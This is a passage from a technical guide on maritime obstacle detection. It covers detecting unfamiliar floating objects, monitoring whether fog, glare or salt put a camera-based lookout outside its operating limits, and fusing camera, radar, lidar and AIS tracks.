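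LaRS provides some evidence for the simpler rule of treating uncertain regions as obstacles. Žust and colleagues tested networks that outline and name each object separately, and that leave a region unnamed when no class scores high enough. About 24% of the predictions for moving or floating obstacles were unnamed. When the team counted these regions as obstacles and ignored all the class names, the best of these networks reached an F1 of 71%, close to KNet's 73%. A developer can apply the same idea by running a box detector alongside a segmentation network and treating any patch of obstacle pixels without a matching box as an unknown object.

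### Measuring what stands above the water

Geometric methods detect obstacles by their height instead of their appearance. A stereo system takes pictures with two cameras a known distance apart. An object appears in slightly different positions in the two images, and the shift, called disparity, gives its range. Software fits a flat surface to the points on the water and reports any group of points that rises above it.

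With cameras two metres apart and 70 pixels per degree, the container's disparity at 500 metres is about 16 pixels. A line of sight just over its top edge meets the water about 17 metres farther away, where the disparity is only about half a pixel smaller. The software therefore has to match the images to within half a pixel to tell the container from flat sea. The difference grows to 2.7 pixels at 100 metres. It is also 2.7 pixels at 500 metres if the cameras are three metres above the water instead of 15, so stereo suits small craft better than large ships.

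A second difficulty is that wave crests can be as high as the obstacle. In waves one metre from trough to crest, the crests rise half a metre above the mean level, the same height as the container. Telling them apart can take several seconds of images, in which a crest moves on while the container stays. Matching can also fail because smooth water has few details to match and sun glitter looks different from each camera. A reflection in calm water appears to lie below the surface. Žust and colleagues write that early stereo methods typically failed on mirroring and glitter.

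Lidar measures range directly, so it avoids the matching problem. *Navigational Safety of Marine Surface Vehicles in Restricted Visibility* gives typical figures for a modern lidar as about 2 centimetres in range and 0.01 to 0.05 degrees in angle. At a spacing of 0.05 degrees, about six rows of beams would strike the container's side at 100 metres and two at 300 metres, though wet steel returns little light at such low angles. The 16-beam lidar that can miss a kayaker at 50 metres would probably miss the container at both distances.

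*LOGOS* (2026) applies the method to roads, where the surface stays still. It uses lidar alone to find tiny obstacles such as fallen rocks and thin poles, without having to identify them. It models the height of the ground and separates points that belong to the road from those above or below it. One of its test sets consists of 1,270 frames chosen because they contain tiny obstacles, so results on it reveal little about how often the method would raise an alarm on an empty road. False alarms are the harder problem on water, because the surface itself moves.

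### Describing the scene in words

Vision-language models learn from images paired with text. Two kinds are relevant here. An open-vocabulary detector takes an image and a phrase, such as "floating container", and draws boxes round whatever matches. A conversational model takes an image and a question and answers in sentences.

Open-vocabulary detectors did poorly on the floating cans. YOLO-World found 20% of them, and 46% of its boxes were correct. Grounding DINO also found 20%, but only 9% of its boxes were correct. YOLO-World processed 76 images a second, and Grounding DINO processed two. Aljundi and colleagues tried several synonyms for "can", which raised YOLO-World's recall by only about 5%.

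Wording can matter more for other objects. Knoop, Samuelson and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Vision-Language Models Across Diverse Coastal Environments*, tested seven models on over 1,000 images from a small vessel off Hawaii. One model identified piers correctly 11% of the time and wharves 6% of the time. When the team replaced both words with "dock", it was right 72% of the time. The models were generally better at matching two pictures of the same kind of coastal object than at finding the object from its name. These results suggest that a developer should test several everyday phrases for each hazard. A list of phrases is easier to extend than a set of training classes, but someone still has to think of each hazard, such as a container, and add it to the list.

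A conversational model can be asked whether a picture shows anything dangerous, without being given a list of hazards. *Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system, built at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU). It was tested on 40 harbour scenes, some of them AI-edited, with ten each showing a fire, a warning sign, a diver's flag and a person overboard. Another language model marked each answer from 0 to 1 for recognising the hazard, explaining why it mattered and proposing a sensible response. The highest-scoring model got 0.87 and took 59 seconds, while a faster one got 0.83 in under six seconds.

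For the container 500 metres ahead, the slower answer would arrive after the ship had covered 457 metres, and the faster one after 44. The worst quarter of all answers included 64% of those on diver's flags and 30% of those on people overboard, but only 1% of those on fires. The models missed the small objects or mistook them for buoys or clutter. Some wrong answers still contained sensible general advice, such as slowing down, so an officer reading only the advice might not notice that the model had missed the hazard. Every scene contained a hazard, so the tests could not measure the rate of false alarms. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

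*LLM-VLM Fusion Framework for Autonomous Maritime Port Inspection* (2026) found that smaller models that can run on board also missed people in distant or low-resolution views.

Christensen and colleagues also tried a quicker first alarm. A vision-language model writes one sentence about the image, and another model turns the sentence into a list of numbers. Software compares this list with those from 1,000 normal scenes and raises an alarm if even the closest is too different. The system takes one to two seconds per image. It flagged all ten edited scenes, which included floating containers, and about 4 of 100 normal ones. With only ten edited scenes, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 26%, and a real container awash may be harder to notice than one pasted into a harbour picture. At one image a second, a 4% false alarm rate would produce 144 false alarms an hour unless the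 software filtered them over time.

For now, a conversational model is better suited to giving a second opinion. When segmentation finds a patch it cannot classify, the system can zoom in, send the cropped image to the model and show the officer the model's description. The description should add information to the alert but not delete it, even if it says "probably seaweed".

### Building a test from objects kept out of training

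To test detection of unseen objects, the developer chooses object types before training starts, for example containers, logs, steel drums and loose fishing floats, and removes every image that shows one from the training data. This includes images where the object appears unlabelled in the background or is labelled with a general class such as "other". Similar-looking objects should be removed too. A network trained on barges may find a container easily because the two look alike, and this would be weak evidence that it can find logs.

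Pretraining makes it difficult to ensure that a model has never seen the test object. Most modern networks are pretrained on very large collections of general images, and vision-language models learn from internet material that certainly includes containers. The developer can then claim only that the object was absent from the maritime training images. Objects built for the test, such as odd-shaped floats in unusual colours, come closer to being new to the model.

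The developer can stage encounters with these obstacles at sea, as for other rare targets. Any report at the right bearing and range should count as a detection, however the system labels the obstacle. The trial also needs hours of recordings with birds, wakes, glare and reflections but no obstacles, so that the tester can count false alarms.

It helps to train a second version of the network that does include the held-out objects, using other examples from other places. Comparing the two versions separates unfamiliarity from poor visibility, as in this hypothetical result:

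| Object | Encounters | Found without training on it | Found after training on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container | 40 | 30 | 36 |
| Steel drum | 40 | 18 | 34 |
| Log | 40 | 9 | 12 |

The drum is hard to detect mainly because it is unfamiliar, so more varied training images may help. The log is hard to detect even for a network trained on logs, which suggests that the cause is the camera, the range or the waves. The developer should report results for each object separately, as for the cells of the coverage grid.

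More encounters make these results more precise only for the three objects tested. For predicting whether the system will detect another kind of object, the sample size is the number of kinds tested, which is three. Even a system that detected ten out of ten kinds drawn at random from everything that floats could still miss about a quarter of all kinds. Nobody can make such a draw, because there is no list to draw from. The test objects are ones that somebody thought of and could obtain, tow out and recover, so they are less likely to include a waterlogged tree with its roots uppermost than a drum.

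A claim based on the test should therefore be limited to the objects, ranges and sea states tested, not extended to "detects unknown objects". Once developers have adjusted the system after seeing it miss an object, such as a drum, that object is no longer unseen, and someone outside the team needs to choose new objects to test the next version.

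## Recognising when conditions exceed the operating limits

While an unfamiliar object affects one patch of the image, fog, darkness or salt on the lens can affect all of it, and the detector may then miss even the kinds of boat it normally detects best. Under IMO's MASS Code, a system should be able to "detect whether its current state of operation meets the ODD" (operational design domain). The Code's examples of alerts include one for a critical system that has exceeded its ODD or is about to, but the Code prescribes no method for detecting this. Instruments can measure some of the relevant conditions, but other problems show up only in the images or in what the detector fails to find.

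### Measuring light, visibility and motion

The example requirement for ten-metre boats had limits of 400 lux, five nautical miles of visibility and one-metre waves. A light sensor on the mast measures the light level, and software can also forecast it from the height of the sun, calculated from the ship's clock and position. Light falls roughly a hundredfold in the half-hour after sunset, so the system should call a lookout before dusk.

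Visibility is harder to measure. The usual sensor shines a beam through a small volume of air beside it and measures how much light the droplets scatter, so the reading covers only the air at the ship. If a fog bank lies two miles ahead, the reading stays normal until the ship enters it, eight minutes later at 15 knots.

The horizon gives a partial check on visibility. It is about eight nautical miles from a camera 15 metres above the sea, so a sharp horizon is good evidence that visibility in that direction exceeds five miles. If the horizon is missing, visibility could be seven miles or one. The edge of a fog bank can also look like the horizon, but it appears lower in the image. For a bank two miles away and a camera with 70 pixels per degree, the difference is about nine pixels. A motion sensor that can place the true horizon to within four pixels can reveal this false horizon, but not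 one 3.4 miles away, where the difference is three pixels.

Motion sensors measure roll and pitch well, but a large ship hardly moves in one-metre waves, so wave height has to come from the wave echoes on the radar or from a rangefinder pointing down at the water. Roll rate matters because turning the camera blurs the image. At the example requirement's 280 pixels per degree and an exposure of a hundredth of a second, the image smears by more than two pixels once the camera turns faster than 0.7 degrees per second. In bright sun the camera can use a five-hundredth of a second, which raises the limit to 3.6 degrees per second. Software can recalculate this limit as the light changes.

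Checking each condition against its own limit also misses poorly tested combinations. A scene with 450 lux, 5.2 miles of visibility and 0.9-metre waves passes every check, though the developer may have tested very few boats in that combination. The system can look up the matching cell of the coverage grid and warn the officer if it contains little test evidence.

### How much fog, rain and glare reduce detection

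Feng, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Gap Between Image Restoration and Navigational Safety in Hazy Conditions*, rendered the same simulated shipping scenes in haze of different densities and ran a YOLO11 detector on them. Average precision fell from 0.70 at 4,000 metres of visibility to 0.59 at 2,000, 0.42 at 800 and 0.16 at 500. Only the haze changed, so differences between ships or backgrounds cannot explain the fall. The visibility at which precision drops sharply depends on the detector and the distance to the ships, so a developer has to repeat the measurement for each system.

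The formula for visibility helps in setting a limit. Contrast falls exponentially with distance, and visibility is the distance at which 2% of the contrast remains. A boat 2.5 miles away keeps about 14% of its contrast when visibility is five miles, but only about 4% when visibility drops to three miles.

On Liang and colleagues' shipboard images, the best detector scored 65.5% in rain and 70.7% in glare, against 71.9% in normal conditions. YOLOX-S lost seven points in rain, and the older CenterNet lost eight. The real losses are probably larger, because the dataset excludes badly blurred frames. *AegisBench* (2026) added artificial water glare to drone images of people. A YOLOv11 detector's recall fell from 89% to 86%, 81% and 67% as the glare grew stronger. Two detectors of different designs lost slightly more recall at every level, which suggests that a second network used as a backup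 would often fail in the same glare.

Software that removes haze can improve detection, but it can also make a visibility check overestimate visibility. In 800-metre visibility, the best of six methods that Feng and colleagues tested raised the detector's average precision from 0.42 to 0.59, which matches its score without dehazing in about 2,000-metre visibility. They argue that such a gain could justify easing traffic restrictions, but that would be risky. The score is an average over simulated ships, and no software can recover a kayak whose contrast is below the camera's noise. On one standard haze measure, a dehazed image taken in 1,300-metre visibility also scored almost as clear as one taken in 3,000-metre visibility, although distant ships were still indistinct. The visibility check should therefore use the camera's raw image.

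### Salt, spray and low sun

Jokela and Kauvo require an electronic lookout to assess its own performance and report it to the officer of the watch. Their example is sunlight reflecting off the sea and saturating the image, meaning that pixels reach their maximum value and record no detail. Software can count saturated pixels in each sector of the view and predict glare from the sun's position and the ship's heading. A tester can verify the check by pointing a calibrated lamp at the camera and photographing standard charts.

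Their list makes a lens wiper optional, which seems too lenient for a camera exposed to spray. *Surround-View Cameras based Holistic Visual Perception for Automated Driving* (2022) distinguishes opaque dirt, such as mud and snow, from translucent water. Both tend to stay in place from frame to frame, while rain and snow in the air keep changing. A ship's motion makes this difference easier to use, because a one-degree pitch shifts the scene by 70 pixels while a salt crust stays in the same place in the image.

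A thin, even film of salt is harder to recognise because it lowers contrast across the whole image, as haze or fog does. Jokela and Kauvo require the views of two cameras to overlap directly ahead, in case one camera fails. Comparing the overlapping images can also distinguish salt from fog, since fog affects both cameras while salt often affects one more than the other. If spray has covered both cameras, the system can wipe one and compare its images from before and after.

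Loss of focus appears as soft edges along the horizon and on distant ships. Jokela and Kauvo allow a camera one second to refocus after zooming or panning, so softness that lasts much longer points to a fault, a dirty lens or haze.

### Unusual scenes and detector failures

A statistical monitor compares the current image with the training images. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, 2026) tested three kinds of monitor on a network that finds runways in simulated landing images. One checked whether the aircraft's position and attitude lay within the ODD. Another measured each image's brightness, colour saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixel values are) and amount of edge detail, and rejected images with extreme values. The third compared the network's internal values with those from correct detections in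 training. The network made an error on 20% of the 2,212 images.

| Monitor | Images rejected | Share of all errors caught | Share of rejected images with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position and attitude | 21% | 23% | 22% |
| Image statistics | 19% | 20% | 21% |
| Internal values | 11% | 20% | 38% |
| All three | 41% | 48% | 24% |

An image picked at random had a 20% chance of containing an error, so knowing that the image statistics had rejected an image barely helped predict whether it contained one. The team counted slightly misplaced boxes as errors, but a lookout would often tolerate them, so the error rates do not transfer directly to ships.

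The image statistics reacted much more strongly to deliberately degraded images, but not always usefully. In heavy artificial fog, they rejected 95% of images, although the network had been right on 70% of those. In moderate artificial frost, the test most like a fouled lens, they detected only about one in six of the network's errors.

A classifier can be right about images unlike its training data and wrong about typical ones. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) simulated a perfect novelty detector for image classifiers. In most tests, the detector let through more than 7% of the classifier's errors. In one example, doubling the brightness of the images reduced accuracy from 94% to 80%, so a monitor that rejected all the brightened images would discard four correct answers for each wrong one.

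A vivid orange sunset may lie far outside the training data even though every boat stands out as a clear silhouette. A grey dinghy on a grey sea may be nearly invisible in an image with typical brightness, colour and edges, so checks on those properties would not flag it.

Monitors that examine the network's internal values come closer to detecting failure, but they may not reveal a missed boat. Dario and colleagues' version examines the boxes that the network draws, so it has nothing to examine when the network misses a boat. Every runway image contained a runway, so an empty result was always wrong, whereas at sea it is usually right. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes discarding a result when the internal features on which it depends are absent. On an empty sea, the features of a boat should be absent, so their absence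 would not by itself indicate a failure.

*Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) describes consistency checks that follow detections through the video, and others that raise an alarm when an object's size or position in the image never occurred in training. These checks can catch a boat that the detector detects only intermittently, but not one that it never finds. The detector's own confidence scores are a poor substitute, since *Navigational Safety of Marine Surface Vehicles in Restricted Visibility* lists unreliable confidence among the effects of blurred edges and moving water.

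### The cost of a 5% false-flag rate

Suppose a monitor checks once a second and wrongly flags 5% of normal scenes. In normal conditions, it would produce 4,320 false flags a day, or three a minute. The usual remedy is to wait for several flags before alerting anyone. The table assumes that errors in successive seconds are independent, that the software decides whether to alert at the end of each block of checks, and that every check raises a flag once conditions have worsened.

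| Rule for an alert | False alerts per day | Longest delay | Distance covered at 15 knots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any flag | 4,320 | 1 second | 8 m |
| 3 flags in 5 seconds | 20 | 7 seconds | 54 m |
| 5 flags in 10 seconds | About one every two days | 14 seconds | 108 m |
| 30 flags in 60 seconds | Practically none | 89 seconds | 690 m |

The errors are not independent, because the scene barely changes from one second to the next. If false flags come in runs of 20 seconds, there are 216 runs a day. The ten-second rule lets all of them through, and the one-minute rule stops most of them. If the whole 5% comes from a single unusual sunset, the run lasts 72 minutes and no practical averaging removes it, because in just ten minutes the ship would travel 2.5 miles, the entire detection range in the example requirement.

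Long runs outside the ODD reduce the hours of use but need not produce many alerts. The MASS Code calls for no more than one alert per situation where practicable, so the sunset should produce one alert, followed by 72 minutes without the detector. Fog may trip the visibility sensor, the horizon check and the image statistics within a minute of each other, and the software should merge these into one message. It should also use different limits for leaving and re-entering the ODD, such as five miles to leave and six to re-enter. Otherwise, visibility that hovers around five miles will cause repeated alerts.

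Only recordings from the ship can show how long the runs are. Under the Code, logged data should be kept for at least 30 days, which is enough for a first estimate.

### Checking against known ships and buoys

The most direct test is whether the detector finds objects that are known to be there. AIS gives the positions of many ships, and the chart gives those of buoys. Software can calculate where each should appear in the image and check for a detection there. It must use the camera's detections before the system combines them with AIS, because the combined output can include ships that the camera missed. It must also allow for movement between reports. In ten seconds, a ship crossing the view at 12 knots travels about 62 metres. At two miles, that shifts it by about 67 pixels in the image from a camera with 70 pixels per degree.

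Suppose the detector normally misses 5% of these targets. If misses are independent, it will miss three in a row only once in 8,000 times, so a total failure becomes obvious after three misses. A partial loss takes longer to notice. Suppose salt raises the miss rate to 20%, and the software raises an alert when the detector misses at least four of the last 20 targets. The software would detect the change 59% of the time, and would raise an alert 1.6% of the time when nothing was wrong. Near a busy port 20 targets may pass in an hour, but on the open ocean that can take days.

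Most ships with AIS are large, so finding them is weak evidence that the detector would find small boats. Buoys provide better evidence. A buoy 3.5 metres high at 4.4 miles looks as tall as a two-metre boat at 2.5 miles, and haze dims the buoy more because it is farther away. If the detector finds the buoy, it would probably find a boat of similar contrast at 2.5 miles, but missing the buoy doesn't mean it would miss the boat.

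When no known targets are in range, a developer could paste an image of a small boat into a copy of the live video and check whether the detector finds it. This would test the detector in the current light and blur, but the result would depend on how realistic the pasted boat looked.

### Matching the response to the cause

A detector operating outside its ODD puts the ship in a degraded state rather than a fallback state, so the response can be proportionate. *SoilingNet* (2019), a paper on car cameras, describes switching everything off whenever a lens is dirty as the simple option, but argues for disabling only part of the output or reducing confidence in it. Its cleaning system sprays warm water on the lens. A ship's system should use fresh water, since seawater leaves more salt behind.

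| Cause | Main evidence | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Salt or spray on one camera | A patch that stays still while the scene moves | Clean the lens and use the overlapping camera meanwhile |
| Low sun | Saturated pixels in one sector | Lower the detector's weight there and ask a person to watch that sector |
| Dusk | Light sensor and sun's height | Hand over to a lookout before the limit |
| Fog | Visibility sensor, lost horizon | Slow down, call a watchkeeper and rely more on radar |
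| Heavy rolling | Motion sensor | Shorten the exposure, then change speed or heading, or call a watchkeeper |
| Unusual scene with no measured cause | Image statistics alone | Record it, and alert only if the detector also misses known targets |
| Known targets missed by every camera | AIS and chart comparison | Treat the detector as failed, slow down and call a watchkeeper |

Glare makes the detector miss more boats, but the boats it does report may well be real. When fusion software lowers the detector's weight, it should therefore stop treating a sector with no detections as clear water, but still pass on any detections for other sensors to check.

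Slowing down gives a ship more time to react, but in thick fog it may not give enough. With one mile of visibility and a 10-knot boat approaching head-on, a ship at 15 knots has 2.4 minutes between first sighting the boat and meeting it. At 5 knots it has four minutes, and stopped it has six. The earlier example needed ten minutes, so the cameras are not sufficient at any speed. The ship then depends on radar, and small boats that radar misses remain a danger.

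Christensen and colleagues focus on the interval between an alert and a person taking over. If an officer needs five minutes to reach the bridge, a ship at 15 knots travels 1.25 miles in that time, and one at 8 knots travels 0.7. On a ship whose bridge is sometimes unattended, the system should therefore slow the ship as soon as it alerts the officer, provided traffic astern allows it.

The fallback state is the last resort, for example when the cameras and radar both fail or when nobody answers the call. It can itself be dangerous, because stopping may be safe in open water but hazardous in a shipping lane. Under the MASS Code, a fallback state should not create an intolerable risk, and the risk assessment may call for several independent fallback states. An unusual image alone should not trigger the fallback state, because a strange sunset could then leave the ship stopped in a shipping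 lane for 72 minutes.

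## Combining detections with radar, AIS and charts

When fog makes a ship rely more on radar, the radar's echoes must appear in the same picture as the cameras' detections. Fusion software combines both with AIS reports and the chart into one list of tracks. Fusion can find a boat that one sensor misses, but it can also perform worse than the best single sensor, so its performance needs separate evidence.

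### One time and one frame

The Norwegian university NTNU built a five-metre ferry prototype, milliAmpere, that has a typical fusion chain. In *milliAmpere* (2022), Brekke, Eide and colleagues describe how the ferry's software converts radar and lidar returns into positions on a shared map, deletes those on land, and groups neighbouring returns into single objects. The software then passes the centre of each group to a tracker, which matches it to an existing track or starts a new one.

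To place a return on the map, the software needs the ship's position, heading, roll and pitch, and the exact mounting angle of each sensor. A one-degree heading error shifts the plotted position of an object one nautical mile away by 32 metres. An AIS report gives the position of the other ship's satellite antenna, which may be 200 metres behind the bow, so the software has to apply the antenna offset that the ship also transmits.

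The sensors also report at different times. A radar that turns 24 times a minute updates every 2.5 seconds, a camera records 25 frames a second, and a ship on a steady course at 12 knots sends an AIS position only about every ten seconds. If the camera's clock is half a second wrong while the ship turns at one degree per second, the bearing is wrong by half a degree, which shifts the measured position of an object one nautical mile away by 16 metres.

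When a new detection arrives, the tracker predicts each track forward to the time of that detection without waiting for the other sensors. It usually assumes that the object keeps its course and speed. A boat at 10 knots moves 13 metres between radar turns. The uncertainty of the prediction grows with time because the boat may turn. In one of the recordings by Dalhaug and colleagues, the tracker lost a boat that manoeuvred quickly and had to start a new track for it.

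### Matching detections to tracks

A gate is the area around a track's predicted position in which the tracker will accept a detection as belonging to that track. Suppose the errors in each direction have a standard deviation of 20 metres for the prediction and 15 metres for the radar. The difference between the predicted and measured positions then has a standard deviation of 25 metres in each direction, the square root of 20² + 15². A circular gate that admits 95% of genuine echoes has a radius of 61 metres.

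Several echoes may fall inside the gate. The simplest rule picks the nearest one, but in waves the nearest echo may be a false one. Probabilistic data association instead gives every echo a weight and uses all of them. For each echo, the software calculates

L = P × exp(−d²/2) / (2π × s² × c)

where P is the probability that the radar detects the boat, d is the echo's distance from the prediction divided by the typical error s, and c is the number of false echoes per square metre. Suppose P is 0.8 and there is one false echo in every square of 100 by 100 metres. An echo 20 metres from the prediction gets L = 0.8 × exp(−0.32) / (2π × 625 × 0.0001), or 1.48. The possibility that the radar missed the boat gets 1 − 0.8 × 0.95, or 0.24. Dividing each value by their sum gives the weights:

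| Explanation | Offset from prediction | Value | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Echo A is the boat | 20 m east | 1.48 | 65% |
| Echo B is the boat | 40 m west | 0.57 | 25% |
| The radar missed the boat | None | 0.24 | 10% |
| Echo C is the boat | 80 m north, outside the gate | Not calculated | 0% |

The weighted average offset is 0.65 × 20 − 0.25 × 40, or 3 metres east. The tracker also gives weight to its prediction, so it moves its estimate by only 400/625 of that offset, about 2 metres. A single clear echo would have reduced the east–west error from 20 metres to 12. With two competing echoes, the error rises to about 21 metres and the next gate remains wide.

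When two boats are close together, their gates overlap. Joint probabilistic data association weighs the possible ways of matching echoes to boats, so that one echo cannot count fully for both. NTNU's multi-sensor trackers use versions of this method.

### Starting and ending tracks

The tracker on milliAmpere also calculates the probability that each track corresponds to a real object. If that probability was 70% before the radar turn in the example, the two echoes raise it to 84%. An empty gate would lower it to 36%, and a second empty gate to 12%. The software passes a track to the ferry's motion planner once the probability is high enough and deletes it when the probability falls too low. A simpler method counts detections, for example by starting a track after three and deleting it after a set number of misses.

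A missed detection should count against a track only if the sensor could have seen the object, and a fused system that ignores this can fail badly. *Context-Aware Sensor Modeling for Asynchronous Multi-Sensor Tracking in Stone Soup* (Larsen and Mathiassen, 2026) tested this on an unmanned boat with a radar that reached 1,612 metres and updated 0.8 times a second. The boat's lidar updated ten times a second but was reliable only to 50 metres, so the track of another boat 500 metres away collected about 12 lidar misses between two radar updates. The tracker assumed a 40% detection probability everywhere, so each miss multiplied the track's weight by 0.6, and 12 misses reduced it to about a five-hundredth.

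The table gives HOTA scores out of 100, which combine how well a system finds the targets, how accurately it places them and how well it keeps each one's identity. The target boats' true positions came from satellite receivers on board.

| Tracker | Sensors | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard joint association, tracks deleted after 30 misses | Radar and lidar | 67.5 |
| Probabilistic, same detection probability everywhere | Radar and lidar | 42.0 |
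| Probabilistic | Radar only | 74.3 |
| Probabilistic, detection probability by range and sector | Radar and lidar | 80.1 |
| The same, with false-echo rate by range and object size | Radar and lidar | 81.4 |

Adding a good short-range sensor to radar lowered performance by 32 points when the assumptions were wrong and raised it by 7 points when they were corrected. The recordings cover only two scenarios, so the size of the gain may not carry over to other boats. But the loss follows from simple arithmetic and would affect any ship that combines a slow long-range sensor with a fast short-range one. Developers therefore have to measure how often each sensor detects each kind of target at each range, and include those figures in the assurance evidence.

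### Why cameras measure direction and radar measures distance

A single camera can estimate an object's distance by assuming that it floats on a flat sea. Software finds the pixel where the hull meets the water and extends a line from the camera through that pixel until it reaches the surface. At long range the line meets the water at a shallow angle, so a small error in the angle causes a large error in the estimated distance.

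The table compares a camera with a radar. The camera is 15 metres up, has 70 pixels per degree and has a one-pixel error. The radar has errors of 10 metres in distance and one degree in bearing.

| Target distance | Radar error in distance | Radar error sideways | Camera error in distance | Camera error sideways |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 nautical mile | 10 m | 32 m | 57 m | 0.5 m |
| 2 nautical miles | 10 m | 65 m | 229 m | 0.9 m |

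Combining the radar's distance with the camera's bearing locates the boat to within about 10 metres by 1 metre at either range. The camera figures are optimistic, because an error of 0.06 degrees in the ship's measured pitch changes the estimated distance at one mile by more than 200 metres.

In *Low Altitude Georeferencing for Imaging Sensors in Maritime Tracking*, Helgesen, Brekke and colleagues tested how this affects tracking, using a radar, a daylight camera and a thermal camera on the shore near Oslo, with the cameras three metres above the water. A small aluminium boat and a kayak, both carrying satellite receivers, moved around at distances of 100 to 400 metres by day and by night. At 400 metres, one pixel covers about 17 metres of distance in the daylight camera and about 70 metres in the thermal camera.

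| Sensors | False tracks (average per recording set) | Time to first track (s) | Track breaks | Time without a track (s) | Time more than 15 m off (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radar | 20 | 15.0 | 28 | 393 | 18 |
| Thermal camera | 113 | 5.1 | 341 | 307 | 197 |
| Daylight camera | 87 | 41.9 (1.4 by day) | 170 | 123 | 103 |
| Both cameras | 223 | 4.5 | 450 | 274 | 212 |

The cameras started tracks sooner, except the daylight camera at night, and left the targets untracked for less time in total. But they placed boats less accurately and produced many more false tracks. Some of the false tracks were seabirds, and others were real boats that counted as false because they carried no receiver. The kayak carried a radar reflector, which most kayaks don't, so the test overstates how well radar would track most kayaks. Fusing the two cameras gave more false tracks than the cameras produced separately,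 223 compared with 200. Helgesen and colleagues suggest that the fused tracker's settings may explain some of its weaker results.

A camera does not measure distance, which matters most on a collision course. If the bearing changes, a series of bearings contains some information about distance. On a collision course the bearing stays constant, so a slow boat nearby produces the same bearings as a fast one far away. For this reason, *Multi-Sensor Tracking for Autonomous Surface Vehicles*, a doctoral thesis from NTNU, treats the loss of both radar and lidar as a major problem. Its camera-only system supported collision avoidance in a trial, but with only one other vessel.

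### Three places to combine the sensors

In late fusion, each sensor has its own tracker and the software merges the finished tracks. *NavEYE* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses a related design that matches combined AIS and radar tracks with camera detections by bearing and distance together. Late fusion is the easiest design to assess because a tester can measure the miss rate of each sensor's chain separately, and a fault in one tracker leaves the others running. After retraining the camera network, the developer has to repeat the camera and merging tests but not the radar tests.

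The drawback of separate chains is that a faint boat must produce a complete track in at least one of them. Suppose the radar detects a boat in 40% of cycles, the camera detects it in 50%, and a track needs detections in three of five cycles. The radar alone starts a track 32% of the time and the camera alone 50%, so at least one of them does so 66% of the time. A single tracker that receives all the detections gets at least one in 70% of cycles and starts a track 84% of the time.

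The same pooling makes false tracks more likely. If each sensor has a 5% chance of a false detection at a given place in each cycle, separate trackers start a false track there 0.2% of the time, compared with 0.8% for the single tracker. All these figures assume that the sensors' errors are independent.

Most of NTNU's research on the milliAmpere ferry fuses detections in one tracker. In recordings from part of the Trondheim Fjord without moored boats, adding bearings from the daylight cameras to lidar made the tracks more accurate and shortened the periods when a target had no track. In the canal, camera detections of moored boats flooded the tracker until the software estimated their distance and used the map to remove them. *Heterogeneous multi-sensor tracking for an autonomous surface vehicle in a littoral environment* (2022) concludes from tests in two environments that the ferry can't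 rely on a single sensor in either. Autoferry's public *Maritime Sensor Fusion Benchmark Dataset* contains the detections and true target positions from that work, so a developer can test a new tracker without hiring boats.

*Maritime object tracking from a commercial vessel using radars, electro-optical cameras* (2025) describes a trial of the method on a commercial vessel off Norway, using two radars and 12 cameras. For each tracked object, the tracker estimates whether radar and cameras can each currently detect it, and it keeps the track when one type of sensor temporarily loses the object. The tracker appeared to confirm true tracks, discard false ones and be more accurate than a single-sensor setup. But nobody recorded the true positions of the other vessels, so the trial cannot give a miss rate.

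Fusing detections in one tracker makes assurance harder, because the result depends on settings that link the sensors, such as the assumed detection probabilities. The tester can still replay recordings with one sensor removed and see which tracks disappear. Some trackers choose between sensors while running. *Adaptive Entropy-Driven Sensor Selection in a Camera-LiDAR Particle Filter for Single-Vessel Tracking* (2026) tracked one inflatable boat from the shore of a marina in Cyprus and at each step used the sensor expected to reduce uncertainty most. Lidar was more accurate close in, and the camera kept the track farther out. The drawback for a lookout is that the software cannot check the sensor it uses against one it ignores.

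A third option is to train one network on several sensors at once. *Navigational Safety of Marine Surface Vehicles in Restricted Visibility* cites PointPainting, a method from road vehicles that attaches an image network's labels to lidar points before a second network detects objects. Such networks can learn to combine signals that are too weak to count as a detection in any one sensor. But training them requires matched recordings from all the sensors in every condition, and recordings of rough seas and night are scarce even for cameras alone.

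A jointly trained network also has only one output, so the radar and camera no longer have separate miss rates. A tester has to treat the network as a new sensor and retest all of it whenever a camera, radar or training set changes. The network may also rely heavily on one sensor. The winning entry in the MULTIAQUA contest, which had thermal and lidar data as well as daylight images, still lost more than half its score on moving obstacles at night. Blanking each input in turn would show how much the network depends on it. A ship that must keep working after a camera fails could run such a network alongside a separate radar tracker.

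### When sensors disagree

A system that accepts a report from either the radar or the camera finds more boats than one that requires both to agree, but it also raises more false alarms. Suppose the radar detects 30% of kayaks and the camera 80%, and each detects 95% of motorboats. Suppose also that the radar raises two false alarms an hour and the camera three, and that two reports agree only if they come within ten seconds of each other and within a sector covering a sixtieth of the view.

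| Rule | Kayaks detected | Motorboats detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either sensor | 86% | Almost 100% | 5 an hour |
| Both sensors | 24% | 90% | 1 in 1,800 hours |

The figures again assume independent errors. A breaking wave that returns a radar echo and looks like a white hull would trigger both alarms at once, so the actual false-alarm rate under the second rule would be higher than calculated. Even so, the rule works well for motorboats, but it fails for kayaks.

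A better rule takes account of what each sensor should be able to detect. Suppose half of the camera's reports of each vessel type are real, and the radar shows nothing where the camera reports a vessel. If the camera reports a large ship, which the radar would miss only 1% of the time, the chance that the ship is real falls to about 1%. If the camera reports a kayak, which the radar would miss 70% of the time, the chance falls only to 41%. Repeated camera reports of large ships that the radar doesn't show would also suggest that the radar has failed.

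The response can also depend on the strength of the evidence. When one sensor reports an object, the system can point a zoom camera towards it or lower the detection threshold in that sector. Camera evidence alone can justify an alert for a nearby kayak on a constant bearing. On a ship with no officer on the bridge, the system could slow down while it gathers more evidence. The developer should set these rules before testing, because changing them alters the miss rate and the false alarm rate as much as retraining would.

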